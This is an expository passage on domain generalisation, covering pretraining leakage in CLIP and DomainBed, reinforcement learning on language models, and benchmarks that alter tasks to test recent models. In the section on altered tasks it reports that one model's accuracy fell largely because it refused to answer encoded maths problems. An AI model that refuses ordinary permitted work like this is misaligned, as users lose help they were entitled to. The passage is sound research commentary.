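The suspicion predates the use of CLIP on these benchmarks. DomainBed's networks start from weights pretrained on ImageNet, whose labelled photographs resemble some of the test domains. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* compares two ways of continuing from those weights with ERM, training only the last layer or training every layer. On OfficeHome, which shows everyday objects in four styles, training only the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy and training every layer gave 65.5%. The two were about equal on the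 photographs in PACS (97.7% and 97.4%). On the PACS sketches, which look least like ImageNet, training only the last layer gave 45.9% and training every layer gave 77.1%. Where the test images resembled ImageNet, then, adapting the pretrained features to the training domains added little.

The pattern disappeared with self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without their labels. With one such method, the same network scored 57.3% on OfficeHome when every layer was trained and 43.4% when only the last layer was. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol* takes this as a sign that the ImageNet labels had leaked information about the test domains. But fixed features would also do well if they were good general features, and self-supervised features may need more adjustment before a linear layer can use them. The comparison shows that the pattern depends on pretraining, but it doesn't distinguish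 between these explanations.

### Removing a visual style from web data

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, ran the experiment that can separate them. They started with about 200 million captioned web images from the LAION collection and distinguished natural images, mostly photographs, from renditions such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They labelled 19,000 images by hand, trained classifiers on most of them, and kept only images that the classifiers could assign to one kind with 98% precision. This left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed the two kinds.

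They then trained the same CLIP architecture from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the cleaned test sets.

| Training images | Natural test images | Test renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural images, 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Natural images, 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
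| Random sample of the collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

A model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as one trained on the random sample, though it was slightly more accurate on natural images. Most of CLIP's apparent robustness to this change of style therefore came from having renditions in its training data.

Some features do carry over between photographs and renditions. An accuracy of 17.8% is far better than guessing, since some of the test sets have hundreds of classes. Models that had seen more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

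On most of the rendition test sets, the model trained only on natural images was about 0.4 times as accurate as one trained on a random sample of the same size. This ratio hardly changed as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to hold for larger sets, which is plausible but untested. The largest training sets for image models are hundreds of times bigger.

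An earlier study by some of the same researchers seemed to suggest that CLIP's robustness was learned, because CLIP still did well after they removed the training images that most resembled the test images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues have since found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. Removing near-copies of test images does not remove the test domain, so a routine check for duplicates would miss this overlap.

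### What fine-tuning adds to pretraining

If a model already starts from CLIP, do the methods for domain generalisation still contribute anything? Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, tested this by dividing the test images according to how well pretraining had already connected them with their labels. CLIP converts an image $I$ and a text $T$ into vectors $f_I(I)$ and $f_T(T)$, and training makes the vectors of matching pairs point in similar directions. The alignment score of an image is the cosine of the angle between its vector and that of its correct label, written as "A photo of a dog", for instance:

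$$\text{alignment}(I,T) = \frac{\langle f_I(I),\, f_T(T)\rangle}{\lVert f_I(I)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(T)\rVert}.$$

They computed the score before any fine-tuning, for five DomainBed datasets. They discarded images that scored below 0.15, because many had wrong labels, and images above 0.4, which often contained the label as written text. They split the rest at 0.21 into well-aligned and poorly aligned images. They trained each method on the full training domains. The table gives average percentage accuracy on held-out domains. CLIPood keeps both the weights and the outputs close to those of the pretrained model.

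| Method | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images | Full test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 | 75.0 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| Trained on the test domain too | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

Fine-tuning with plain ERM made CLIP worse on average, and nearly all of the decline was on images it had handled well before. Much of the advantage of MIRO and CLIPood over ERM therefore comes from preserving what the model learned in pretraining.

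Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods exploit pretrained features and fail to learn new ones that generalise, but their results suggest a milder conclusion. Fine-tuning CLIP with CLIPood raised its score by 9.0 points on poorly aligned images and 5.7 points on well-aligned ones. This closed about a third of the gap between CLIP and a model that also trained on the test domain for poorly aligned images, and nearly half for well-aligned ones. About two thirds of the remaining gap on poorly aligned images comes from one dataset, the wildlife photographs of Terra Incognita, where CLIPood scored 19.9% and the model with access to the test domain scored 83.2%.

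A low alignment score also doesn't mean that similar images were absent from the pretraining data. Scores tended to be lower when the object was small in the picture, and such images are probably harder for any model. Teterwak and colleagues also measured how closely each test image resembled its nearest neighbour among 400 million LAION images, but this similarity predicted accuracy only weakly. Apparently, having a similar picture in the training data isn't enough, because the model must also have learned to connect it with the right label.

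### Pretraining and reinforcement learning in language models

Pretraining a language model is ERM on a very broad mixture of text. A test on any kind of text in the mixture involves no new domain, although a kind that makes up 0.1% of the tokens has little influence on the average loss. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, which works differently. The model writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and training makes answers with a high reward $r$ more likely. If $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$, the objective is

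$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal D}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[r(x,y)].$$

The developers choose the prompt distribution $\mathcal D$, but the current model generates the answers, so the training data change with $\theta$, much as in performative prediction.

Training on rewards can strengthen a shortcut. Suppose a shortcut solves 95% of the training problems, while a general method solves 90% because long calculations sometimes go wrong. If the model uses the shortcut with probability $p$ and the general method otherwise, its expected reward is $0.90 + 0.05p$, so training pushes $p$ towards 1. As $p$ rises, the model uses the general method less often, so training has fewer chances to reward it. On new problems where the shortcut works 30% of the time, the model will then do far worse than it could have with the general method.

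*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on small Qwen2.5 models. The 7-billion-parameter model started at 68.8% on the MATH benchmark. Reinforcement learning raised this to 74.0% whether it used the training problems or the test problems, so the model had learned little that was specific to individual problems. Supervised fine-tuning on question–answer pairs lowered accuracy to 23.6%, or to 42.0% when the answers included worked reasoning.

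Reinforcement learning helped less as the test problems became less like the training data. Chen and colleagues trained models on 2,000 similar problems and tested them on five sets of 80, each less similar to the training problems than the last. The 7-billion-parameter model's gain over its starting point fell from 7.25 points on the closest set to −2.5 on the farthest, and the 3-billion-parameter model's fell from 2.25 to −3.75. Since 2.5 points is only two problems out of 80, the shrinking benefit is better established than the eventual harm. In another experiment, training on hard problems improved performance on easy ones more than training on easy problems improved performance on hard ones. These models are too small and too old to indicate how current ones behave.

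### Current models on altered tasks

Evidence from 2026 comes mainly from altering tasks that models already do well. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, rewrote competition mathematics problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the word order or writing the text in a zigzag, and told the models how to decode most of them. Average accuracy fell by only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, but this was due to refusals to answer rather than poor reasoning. The five open-weight models generally did much worse, with average losses of up to 54%. Some of these losses may be due to long answers, since any that reached the 32,000-token limit counted as wrong.

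Other researchers changed the task so that the right answer changed too. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) had models predict the output of 684 short programs, first for the published inputs and then for ten new inputs per program. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) altered facts in a football database, such as players' birth dates and countries' capitals, and asked questions that the models had to answer from the tables. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeats a test by Lo and Lo, who changed the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks, for instance by requiring lowercase filenames.

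| Altered task | Model | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs to programs | Gemini 3 Pro | none |
| New inputs to programs | GPT-5 Nano | 0.2 |
| New inputs to programs | GPT-5.2 | 19.5 |
| Altered football facts, hardest questions | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.4 |
| Altered football facts, hardest questions | GPT-5.4 Mini | 18.9 |
| Altered programming tasks | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 13.3 |
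| Altered programming tasks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 15.8 |

The losses vary more between models than between types of task. Gemini 3 Pro predicted all the new outputs correctly for 97% of the programs, while GPT-5.2 did so for 56%. Renaming the variables, which leaves the right output unchanged, also lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 99% to about 76%. Its score on the published version may therefore be misleading, perhaps because it had seen those programs in training. Spiess and colleagues used the default settings, and more reasoning might have helped.

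GPT-5.4 Mini lost no points on questions that required reading one row of a table, but lost 10.1 points on questions that required combining tables. In many of the changed answers that Wang and Liu inspected, the explanation relied on real-world facts instead of the table. But the hardest level has only 74 questions, both commercial models are small, and the prompt did not ask for step-by-step reasoning.

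The altered programming tasks may be somewhat harder than the originals, so overfitting may not explain the whole drop. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports more direct evidence of exposure to test material. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared to state rules that occurred only in the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks in another benchmark, compared with one task for its predecessor. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which has only been pretrained, reproduced 96% of the problems in the HumanEval programming benchmark along with their reference solutions. Counting every reproduced example as wrong lowers its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6%. This overcorrects, because the model could presumably have solved some of them anyway, but the same adjustment lowers DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base's average by only 1.5 points.

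Results on rewording need careful interpretation. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, tested eight open models, none of them at the frontier, on rephrased questions with unchanged answers. GPT-OSS-20B solved 94.8% of grade-school mathematics problems as originally written, but only 38.0% under every wording. Small error rates can produce a gap this large. Problems had about 20 rewordings on average across the benchmarks, and a model with an independent 5% chance of error on each of 20 wordings would get all of them right for only 36% of problems. For stronger models, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) lists large drops, such as GPT-5.2 falling from 100% to 60% on one reworded olympiad problem, but these are selected examples and don't measure the average effect.

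### What broader data cannot fix

Broader data can break a spurious correlation, but only if they contain enough counterexamples. In Colored MNIST, shape is right on 75% of images and colour on 85% of the pooled training images. Add environments in which colour is right only 10% of the time, and let them make up a fraction $m$ of the new mixture. Colour is then right on

$$85 - 75m$$

per cent of the images, which is below 75% only if $m$ exceeds 13%. With 5% or 10% of such images, ERM still follows colour. A flexible model can do better if something else in the image reveals its environment, because it can then learn to read colour differently there. This is a real advantage of training large models on varied data, though it gives no guarantee for an environment of a new kind.

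Some relations have no counterexamples anywhere in the data. If every hospital takes most of its X-rays of collapsed lungs after inserting a chest tube, pooling a thousand hospitals only gives a more precise estimate of the same misleading correlation. Similarly, nearly every document gives the same capital for a country, so pretraining seldom requires a model to distinguish the actual capital from the one a given table lists. The small 7-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues trained on MATH solved 74.8% of ordinary problems but 41.2% of those that replaced a mathematical rule with an invented one. In one example, the model used the usual order of operations even though the problem had changed it.

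More data also can't settle what a label means when its meaning varies. The date 03/04/2026 is 4 March to an American and 3 April to a Briton. If 70% of the writers in a corpus put the month first, the best prediction without further context is 4 March with 70% probability, however large the corpus. That prediction is usually wrong for a British hospital's records. Information about who wrote the date helps, just as the annotators' profiles helped in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

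Meanings can also change after the training data are collected, and more old examples then reinforce the old rule. Stating the new rule in the prompt doesn't always solve this. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an experiment in which Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task file to contradict a rule from the hidden tests, and Kimi K3.1 kept applying the old rule.
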